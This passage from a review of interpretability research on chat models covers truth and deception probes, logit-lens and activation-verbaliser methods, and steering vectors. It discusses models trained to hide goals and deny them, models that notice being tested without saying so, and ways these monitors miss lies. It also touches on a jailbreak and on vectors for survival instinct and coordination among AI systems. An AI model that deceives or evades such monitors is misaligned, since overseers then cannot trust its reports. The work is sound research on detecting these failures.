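For politicians not in the half used for training, the best head's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.854 with the real scores. A small non-linear network did about as well, at 0.855, which supports the claim that the representation is linear.

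Kim and colleagues also ran a control task to check whether the probes were flexible enough to fit any set of scores. They shuffled the scores among the politicians and repeated the procedure, and the correlation dropped to about 0.15. It probably isn't zero because the best of 1,024 probes will correlate slightly with shuffled scores by chance.

Shuffling rules out chance but doesn't show what the probes detected, which may be mostly party membership. Suppose half the politicians are Democrats and every Democrat scores to the left of every Republican. A probe that detected only party, and ordered the members of each party at random, would reach a rank correlation of 0.75. The actual correlation is higher, so the probes seem to capture some differences within parties, but party alone could account for most of it. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn more generally, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation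 of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, that single-axis political concepts can mix several concepts.

Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The average prediction of the 32 best heads had a correlation of 0.798 with human ratings of the outlets' slant. This is the best evidence that the probes had picked up something more general than memorised voting scores. Adding the probes' directions to the model's activations also changed the slant of its essays.

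Even so, the direction may encode whose views the text is describing rather than a view the model holds. In an essay on immigration written by Mistral 7B, another chat model in the study, the probe gave liberal readings for the passages presenting the case for immigration and conservative readings for those presenting the case against it.

### Negation, harder tasks and different wording

Truth probes need to be tested on negated statements, unlike Kim and colleagues' probes. A probe could score well on true statements like "The city of Paris is in France" by detecting that the two names often occur together. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is also true, but its two names don't often occur together, so negated statements can show whether a probe detects truth or familiar pairings.

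Poulis and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta chat model. From layer 4 on, a probe trained on plain statements about cities separated true from false almost perfectly. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. They labeled nearly every true statement false and nearly every false one true, as a detector of familiar pairings would. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements. A researcher who tested the layer 5 probe only on plain statements would have seen excellent results and mistaken it for a truth detector.

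*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, using the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B as well as newer models. Its hypothesis was that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the type of probe. Poulis and colleagues summarise its overall findings as showing that probes generalise well across simple logical changes but less well to broad quiz questions.

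Probes trained on simple tasks failed on related tasks that need intermediate steps. A probe trained to check whether two listed cities are both in a given country scored 0.57 when the task was to count how many of five cities were in the country. A probe trained directly on the five-city task reached 0.82, so the hidden states did contain information about the answer, but along a different direction. Probes for one-step sums likewise did worse on two-step and three-step sums.

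Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements also produced truth directions almost perpendicular to those from the bare statements. This is a further problem for the dishonesty claim about Llama 2 Chat, because Zou and colleagues' template, too, tells the model to evaluate an answer. The resulting direction may not be one the model uses when it is only answering a question.

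The design of a probe sometimes determines the result. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers from two reasoning models to separate problems that were beyond the model from problems it could have solved on another attempt. Two probes with different training designs ranked these two kinds of failure in opposite orders from the same activations.

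### Deception probes in newer models

A deception probe is meant to detect when a model outputs a statement it believes to be false. Many of these probes derive from another experiment by Zou and colleagues, who told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person and followed both instructions with the same statement. The probe is trained to predict from the activations which instruction preceded the statement.

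In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested probes of this kind on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies from Google's Gemma 2 9B. The usual pair of instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, an upper limit that a user could not count on reaching. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, and the choice of training facts for less than 3%. Natarajan and colleagues take this to mean that the probes capture an intent to deceive. They also cite earlier findings that such probes raise false alarms on fiction and role-play, which suggests that the probes capture much else as well.

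One candidate is whether the model is following instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the false answer obeys an instruction and the true one breaks it. For example, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". In a second test, earlier examples make the false answer more likely than the true one. They also had Llama 3.3 70B play characters such as a flat-earther. They placed the character's false answers and the ordinary assistant's true answers after the same character prompt, so the probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart.

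| Probe | Character prompt for both answers | False answer more likely | False answer follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty probe from 2023 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| "Did you lie?" probe from 2026 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Zou and colleagues' honesty probe scored 0.07, which means it almost always rated the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. All the earlier probes did worse than chance on this test, except one whose scores tended to be inverted anyway. The new probe's training data included instructions to answer falsely, so its perfect scores on the last two tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its 0.98 with the character prompts is more informative. The researchers expect other confounders to remain, since on a newer Gemma model the "Did you lie?" probe passed all of their confounder tests and still scored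 only 0.17 with the character prompts.

A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a threshold with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at 1%. Deception is presumably rare in ordinary use, so a monitor would need a strict threshold. The probe also read the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts from another, Gemini. It therefore can't have detected whether Gemini internally represented its statements as lies, and worked more like a text classifier.

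A text-only baseline helps test whether a probe has detected hidden knowledge. The researcher gives the same transcripts to a classifier that never sees the activations. If the probe does no better than this classifier, it provides no evidence of hidden knowledge. *Caught in the Act* (2025), for example, compared its deception probes with GPT-4o reading the same arguments.

The best test of a lie-detecting probe is a lie that looks identical to an honest answer. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour, such as treating the user as female, and to deny it when asked. They kept only cases where the model's written reasoning mentioned the secret. This filter matters because a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. On lies that a prompt had requested, two activation probes had median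 balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 and 0.81. On the trained-in lies, these fell to 0.52 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Another model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but selecting cases by that reasoning favoured it. Cooney and colleagues also found an error in the threshold code of an influential earlier study. Correcting it lowered that study's detection rate at 1% false alarms from at least 96% to 73%.

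Later probes did much better on the same kind of model. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained several types of probe on about 153,000 transcripts, including larger non-linear probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. On eight models with hidden goals, the largest type of probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 at telling false denials from honest ones. These probes also outperformed text-based monitors at catching AI agents that pursued hidden tasks.

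However, they got 0.913 without using activations, by asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of "No" and "Yes". After a lie, "No" tended to be relatively more probable, even if the model still answered "Yes". As with the 13B version of Llama 2 Chat, reading the activations improved little on asking a well-chosen question.

One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when its system prompt identified the user as a business customer. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt identified a free user, the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, and that this persona in some sense believes it has no hidden goal. The probe may instead have missed the lie, and deciding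 between these explanations would require evidence of what the model believes that doesn't come from the probe.

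## Translating hidden states into words

A probe can detect only the concept in its training labels, so the researcher has to guess in advance what to look for. Other methods turn an activation into text, which could reveal something nobody thought to look for. But the text may come from the translation method and not from the activation.

### The logit lens

The simplest method borrows a step from the end of the model. It compares an activation $x^l$ from an earlier layer with the output vectors $u_t$, which the model normally does only after its last layer:

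$$z^{(l)}_t = u_t \cdot \text{norm}(x^l)$$

Here norm is the rescaling that Llama 2 applies to the final vector. The top-scoring tokens are the ones the model would be most likely to write if it skipped its remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, called the logit lens, in 2020. It needs no training.

Wendler and colleagues used the logit lens on the Llama 2 base models to test the popular belief that models trained mostly on English work in English and translate only at the end. English made up about 90% of Llama 2's training text, and Chinese only 0.13%. One of their prompts listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the translation blank. They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could compare the probabilities of the Chinese and English words at every layer.

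In the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. The probability of "flower" rose sharply around the middle layers and then declined, and the Chinese word became more probable in the last few layers. In the 70B model, English was more probable from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese from layer 71 to layer 80. The pattern was similar in the two smaller models, and it also appeared when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence instead of translating. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a Chinese word.

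Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's middle layers represent the concept of a flower in no particular language, rather than translating it into English and back. In their account, this representation lies closer to the English output vector because the model saw so much English in training. The logit lens would return "flower" under either explanation, because it can only return the best-matching tokens in the vocabulary. It also can't show most of a middle-layer vector, which lies in directions that hardly affect the logits. Telling the two explanations apart requires an intervention, and other researchers later attempted one by swapping activations between prompts.

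A variant called the tuned lens trains an adjustment for each layer so that the layer's vector better predicts the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because the adjustment might learn to turn an internal "flower" into the final Chinese word, which would hide the internal English they were looking for. All trained translators carry a similar risk, since training can improve the text by some measure while making it less informative about the activation.

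### Letting the model describe its own activations

Researchers can get sentences instead of single tokens by inserting an activation into a second prompt and letting the model continue from there. Patchscopes is the general framework for this. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with Diana, Princess of Wales. The researcher gives a 40-layer model her name and title and records the activation at "Wales" after each layer. A second prompt lists a few names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder. The researcher replaces the placeholder's activation with one of the recorded ones, and the model writes a description based on it.

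The descriptions show how far the model has got in identifying who "Wales" refers to. Across many people, places and television shows, the right description usually appeared within the first 20 layers. Hussein and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with probes on eight tasks, such as naming a country's largest city. Patchscopes did better in the early layers on seven of them, while probes did better in some later layers on four. However, the scoring favoured Patchscopes because it counted an answer as correct if it appeared after inserting the activation at any layer of the second run, which gave the method dozens of attempts.

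Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time and tested it on Llama 2 70B Chat. Their second prompt has a user message of five placeholder tokens, followed by the start of a reply, "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They overwrite all five placeholders at layer 3 with the activation they want to explain, whatever layer it came from. The chat model then writes a summary as if the activation were a message from the user.

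A model that has begun a sentence will finish it, so part of the summary may have nothing to do with the activation. If the text is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have supplied only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore score each token $t_i$ by how much the insertion raised its probability:

$$\text{score}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

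Here $I$ is the second prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the summary so far and $h$ is the inserted activation. If "tourist" is equally likely with and without $h$ after "Mount Everest is a popular", it scores zero. This discounts words that follow from the earlier text, but not associations the model may make while writing the summary. For example, if $h$ encodes only Everest and the summary begins with "Nepal", that word will score highly because $h$ made it more likely.

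To test SelfIE quantitatively, Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, which generates scenes for text-based games. Each scene described a series of actions that left an object in one of two states. The researchers took the activation at the object's last mention and had the model use it to choose between the states. On 3,400 scenes, the model chose correctly 60 to 80% of the time, and it did better with activations from later layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples had similar accuracy, but SelfIE needed no training.

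Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the summaries are faithful. But with two options, guessing would be right half the time, so the bottom of that range is not impressive. The scene's text also determines the answer, so the test shows only that the activation retains some of the text's content.

SelfIE's summaries of hidden states can also help explain a model's behaviour. In one case, a string of exclamation marks helped a prompt get past the model's safety training, and the summaries suggested that the marks created urgency. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the summaries alone don't show that urgency made the model comply. Stronger evidence comes from using the summaries to edit the model. Training a layer to stop producing activations with harmful summaries cut the success rate of a prompt-injection attack by about 85%. The summaries therefore track something that matters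 for this behaviour, although retraining a layer can change much more than the concept in the summary.

### Activation oracles

SelfIE relies on the model making sense of an input it never met in training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead fine-tuned a copy of a model to answer questions about the original's activations. The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own state $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

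$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the state already there, so activations of very different sizes have a comparable effect.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers, of three kinds:

- questions about a hidden system message, such as what tone it told the assistant to adopt, using activations from the conversation
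- yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in the original text

The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can produce it in any quantity. Training takes fairly little compute, at 90 GPU-hours for the Llama 3.3 70B oracle.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle's training questions can cover only things whose answers the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training on reconstruction. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two fine-tuned copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser, AV, reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The activation reconstructor, AR, reads only the description and tries to produce the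 original activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass through the text it outputs. It generates several descriptions of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction.

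This objective does not reward readable English, and in early experiments some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that style. Fine-tuning on the summaries alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

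The descriptions can reveal things that researchers wouldn't have thought to train a probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations kept referring to Russian long before the model began to reply, and before the message contained any plausible cue. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. The evidence came from the data itself, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

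The descriptions can also be badly wrong. The verbaliser often invents details about the text, such as quotations or historical sources that don't appear in it. These errors did not become less common with training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

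### The text-inversion objection

A reader who has the prompt can catch an invented quotation. True claims are a harder problem, because anyone could have made them from the prompt alone. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this problem text inversion, meaning that the oracle decodes the words near the activation and paraphrases them. Much of an oracle's training rewards this skill. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives an example in which a model is about to backtrack in a calculation, and the oracle answers that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. If the preceding text mentions modular arithmetic, the answer may add nothing to it.

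*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on a benchmark that earlier papers had used to show that verbalisers work. Its questions are about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The paper compared Patchscopes and a trained verbaliser, a forerunner of activation oracles, with the same model given only the original text and the question.

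| Model | Patchscopes | Trained verbaliser | Text only, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The text-only baseline was as accurate as the better verbaliser on Llama and more accurate on Ministral. Good scores on this benchmark are therefore no evidence that a verbaliser does more than reconstruct the text, although the result doesn't prove that these verbalisers were reconstructing it.

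Li and colleagues next tested whether a text could be reconstructed from its activations. They trained a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages to do this, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary chat model along with the question. When the inverter had the activations of every token at one layer, the chat model answered about 64% of the questions correctly on average, the same as the trained verbaliser. Activations evidently preserve enough of the input for a verbaliser to answer the questions by reconstructing it.

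A verbaliser's answers can also draw on its own knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, which gave the target models facts that the verbaliser lacked. In one version, they shuffled the attributes so that a person's name no longer hinted at, say, their country or favourite food. The trained verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. In another version, where the attributes were invented too, both methods scored zero on all six kinds of question.

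The zero scores are weaker evidence against the verbalisers than they seem. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers to each question, a linear probe trained on the target's activations reached only 18 to 38%. The facts may have been barely present where the verbalisers read, in which case even a perfect verbaliser would have failed. The shuffled version is better evidence because the verbaliser's answers there contradicted what the target had learned.

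### Models with a secret word

A test can avoid text inversion by asking the verbaliser about something that isn't in the text. Researchers have fine-tuned models to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The verbaliser gets activations from prompts that don't contain the word, so it can't find the word by reconstructing the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with a different secret word. Their oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a second task, where Llama 3.3 70B secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle's lead was smaller (59% to 52%). On one of their three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's outputs did better than the oracle.

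Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a cleaner version of this experiment with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They took four open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B) and trained three copies of each, with each copy concealing one word: "moon", "ship" or "snow". They then applied the original model's verbaliser, which had not been trained on the copies, to each copy's hidden states. The secret word appeared in the explanations at 14 to 27% of token positions, depending on the copy.

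A further comparison covered only positions where the three copies of a model had read exactly the same text. A copy's own word appeared at 12 to 25% of these positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The text and the verbaliser were the same each time, so the difference must have come from the activations.

This shows that verbalisers can convey information that is in the activations and not in the prompt. It probably doesn't conflict with the results on invented people, because the verbaliser had already learned the word "moon", while the fictional biographies were new to it. A secret word is also easy to detect, because fine-tuning a model to hint at one word can leave a trace of it almost everywhere. A motive that matters in only a few situations may not leave such a widespread trace.

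*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, gives further support. The researchers did arithmetic on activations before verbalising them. For example, adding the vectors for "Paris" and "Japan" and subtracting the one for "France" should give something like "Tokyo". Across about 30,000 analogies, the expected word appeared in 80 to 87% of descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never did. Because some targets might be easy to guess from one of the added words, such as "Tokyo" from "Japan", the researchers looked separately at analogies where the description of that word alone never included the target. The rate was still 77 to 82%.

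They then subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo version's activation on the same prompt and translated the difference into words. This revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text is the same in every conversation.

A verbaliser's failure to name something is much weaker evidence. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected that training an oracle on a secret-keeping model's activations would make it especially good at interpreting that model. They worked with versions of Qwen3 8B trained only on the Taboo game. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret. Oracles trained on copies with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, even though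 a probe could still find the word inside the oracle. These oracles had learned not to report the one concept that was always present in their training data. An auditor who trained a special oracle for a suspicious model could therefore end up with a worse tool, and might be reassured when it failed to name a secret.

None of these tests used Llama 2 Chat, for which SelfIE remains the main evidence of this kind.

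### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

The secret-word tests show that descriptions carry information from the activation, but whether they also explain what the activation does is disputed. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that NLA training rewards the wrong thing, because a description can do well by letting the reconstructor identify the activation even if it is wrong about the activation's role. In the same way, an inaccurate but distinctive nickname can still pick out the right person.

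*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves a version of the claim that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that the verbaliser's explanations are accurate. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "casual" and "formal" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, even though every statement about tone would now mean the opposite.

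Such a swap is unlikely when training starts from ordinary English summaries, but the starting point does matter. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers deliberately started an NLA from implausible descriptions. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one, although judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the researchers don't call the implausible claims false, because they can't rule out that an odd description is right about the underlying computation. Reading a plausible description isn't enough to confirm it either.

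Denamganaï then tested whether the released NLAs for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B help a reader tell true accounts from false ones. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, another language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two details. For a conversation about library hours, a false account might change Sunday to Saturday. The score is the share of the possible improvement over shuffled evidence, from 0% for useless evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking.

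The explanations were good for identifying which conversation an account described, with scores of 58 to 74% for Qwen, but much worse for telling a true account from close alternatives. On that second task, a language model reading the explanations scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while the same model reading the conversation itself scored 92 to 100%. When the model read an activation oracle's answer instead of the explanation, it scored 19%, although the oracle had received only a generic request and no question about the disputed details. The logit lens gave at most 7%.

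An overseer could get these accounts by reading the conversation. Denamganaï's other test measured something the conversation doesn't show, which is whether a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. This was checked by running each question again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect from the activation. The NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and a reader of any of the three kinds of text could recover little about its effect. This is the most damaging result for verbalisers as explanations, because the activation contained the reason for the answer and the translation left it out.

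Defenders of NLAs can point to experiments in which editing a description changed the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model usually ended the couplet with "rabbit". They changed the description to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The second line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the system message rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model more likely to give an odd number, though the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

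Šekrst and Geld accept that these states affect the output, but object to calling the second one a belief about rewards. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react to it as it would to an extra sentence in the prompt. They make a similar point about whether a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these 10, Opus 4.6 never mentioned it in its output. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, but the rate would also fall if the state tracked only how artificial a prompt looks, without any belief about being tested.

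### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking the chat model why it answered as it did takes far fewer resources, but Chen and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a faithful answer. The model has access to the whole conversation when it writes its explanation, so it can give a sensible reason that played no part in the original reply. A verbaliser receives only the activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this leaves it less room to add its own inferences. They also think it may report honestly on a model that would lie if asked, because its reward depends on describing the activation fully. Li and colleagues' shuffled biographies give reason to doubt that a verbaliser adds less, because theirs filled in answers from its own knowledge. Asking can also work surprisingly well. In one case, "Did you respond truthfully?" caught false denials about as reliably as the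 best probes. But a self-explanation isn't tied to any particular activation, so a researcher can test it only by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. With an NLA, the researcher can edit the description, turn it back into a vector and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

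## Changing behaviour by adding a direction

Editing an NLA's description changes a model's behaviour only when the researcher adds the resulting vector to an activation. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) computes the vector directly from the model's own activations, without a description. Panickssery and colleagues developed CAA on Llama 2 Chat, and several other groups have since retested it on those models.

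### How the method works

CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, one that shows the behaviour under study and one that shows its opposite. For corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct or change the system, one question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang and less formal language. Answer A consents and answer B doesn't. The researcher then works as follows:

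1. Put the question into the chat template twice, followed once by the letter of the answer that matches the behaviour and once by the other letter.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation at the letter, at one chosen layer.
3. Subtract the activation for the non-matching letter from the activation for the matching one.
4. Average these differences over all the questions to get the steering vector $v$.
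5. When the model answers a new prompt, add a multiple of $v$ at the same layer, at every token after the prompt.

In symbols, with $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ for the two activations from question $i$,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big), \qquad x' = x + c\,v$$

The multiplier $c$ is positive to promote the behaviour and negative to suppress it. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to the same length, so a multiplier of 1 changes the activations by the same amount for every behaviour.

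The activation at an answer letter probably contains information about the kind of answer that follows, such as whether it is sycophantic or corrigible, because Llama 2 Chat tends to justify whatever letter it has been given. After a sycophantic choice, the 7B model wrote reasons for agreeing with the user even where it would normally disagree.

The difference between the two answers' activations also contains the answer letter, which averaging has to cancel. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the first tracking the letter and the second tracking the behaviour. In one question, the matching answer is A, with activation (3, 2), and B has activation (−3, 1), so the difference is (6, 1). In another, the matching answer is B, with activation (−3, 3), and A has activation (3, 0), so the difference is (−6, 3). The average is $v = (0, 2)$, in which the letter differences cancel. If a new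 reply has activation (1, 1), adding $v$ gives (1, 3) and subtracting it gives (1, −1). If A had been the matching answer in both questions, the average would have been (6, 2), and adding it would mostly push the model towards the letter A.

More elaborate methods can compute a direction from the same pairs, but *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) found that the mean difference steered best on most datasets.

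### Results on multiple-choice questions

Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for each of seven behaviours, using 290 to 1,000 questions per behaviour, and tested it on 50 held-out questions in the 7B and 13B chat models. They started each reply with "My answer is (". One of them explains in the comments on *steering llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* that they added the vector at every token of that phrase. The score is the average probability of the letter that matches the behaviour.

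To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried multipliers of 1 and −1 at every layer. The effect peaked around layer 13 of 32 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model. They chose the layer using the test questions, which can make results look slightly better than they are. However, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) also chose layer 13 of the 7B model, using separate validation questions, and Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, chose layers 11 to 13. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that using the same multipliers at every layer could have skewed their search, because the best strength may differ between layers.

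These are the 13B scores, with the vector at layer 13 and no system message describing the behaviour:

| Behaviour | A high score means the model... | Subtracted | Unchanged | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | sides with other AI systems | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | accepts correction or change | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | makes things up or accepts a false premise | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
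| Myopic reward | prefers a quick reward to a larger, later one | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | accepts being shut down | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | puts agreement with the user above accuracy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | declines the request | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Most of these shifts are large, given that the only change is one vector at one layer. However, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 0.63 to 0.60, which contradicts the paper's description of the steering as consistent for all seven behaviours. A gap of 0.03 on 50 questions could easily be noise, but the vector clearly didn't raise the score. In the 7B model, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score from 0.69 to 0.62, and adding the myopia vector lowered the myopia score slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73.

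The effect of CAA depends on the particular direction added. Raj tested whether any vector of the same size could have moved the scores, using Llama 2 7B Chat, three newer models and the same seven behaviours. At the settings he selected for Llama 2, CAA moved the probability of the target answer by 0.168 on average in the intended direction. Random vectors of equal length moved it by 0.004, and vectors computed after randomly swapping the two answers within pairs moved it by 0.002. When he scaled random vectors until they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as CAA did, they moved the probability by 0.014.

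Telling the model how to behave is a tougher comparison. Panickssery and colleagues wrote a short system message for each behaviour, such as one telling the 13B model that it is myopic and cares only about immediate reward. The vector alone scored higher than the message alone for four behaviours, and the message scored higher for myopia, sycophancy and refusal. Using both gave the highest score for five of the seven. They acknowledge that better prompts might have done better, and later results on a newer model, Google's Gemini 1.5, seem to support that caution. Alex Turner, a co-author of the paper, and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors that raised Gemini's scores on TruthfulQA by more than 10%. After an update to the model, prompting improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and they ended the project.

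### From multiple choice to free text

Users mostly want written answers, so Panickssery and colleagues also removed the answer options and let the model write freely. GPT-4 rated each reply from 0 to 10 for how much of the behaviour it showed. The 7B model's average ratings over 50 prompts were:

| Behaviour | Subtracted | Unchanged | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
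| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

In this table, adding the vector increased the behaviour and subtracting it decreased the behaviour in five of the seven categories, although the paper's introduction reports this for all seven. The refusal vector had almost no effect, and subtracting the AI coordination vector raised the rating.

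In the same 7B model, adding the refusal vector made the model choose refusing answers more often, raising its multiple-choice score from 0.74 to 0.89, but did not make it refuse more in free text. The sycophancy vector had the opposite result, failing on multiple choice and working in free text. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) retested the published vectors on two models and found the same pattern. Three AI judges, whose ratings closely matched human ones, found more sycophancy and hallucination in the steered text but no clear change in refusal.

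Raj's free-text results, pooled over his four models, agree with the earlier results on sycophancy and refusal but not on hallucination. Sycophancy was lowest when he subtracted the vector and rose steadily to its highest level when he added it, whereas adding the refusal vector did not raise refusal above its normal level. Hallucination rose slightly whether he added or subtracted the vector. He used only 24 prompts per behaviour and limited the strength of steering to protect the models' other abilities, so his test could have missed effects that stronger steering would produce.

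A single example can make steering look more or less effective than it is. Panickssery and colleagues show the 7B model agreeing to a more formal tone after they add the corrigibility vector at layer 13 with a multiplier of 2. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, asked the corrigibility-steered model the same question. It authorised the change when the prompt listed two options, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. The main experiments in that paper used the same layer and multiplier, so small differences in set-up or sampling may determine which reply appears.

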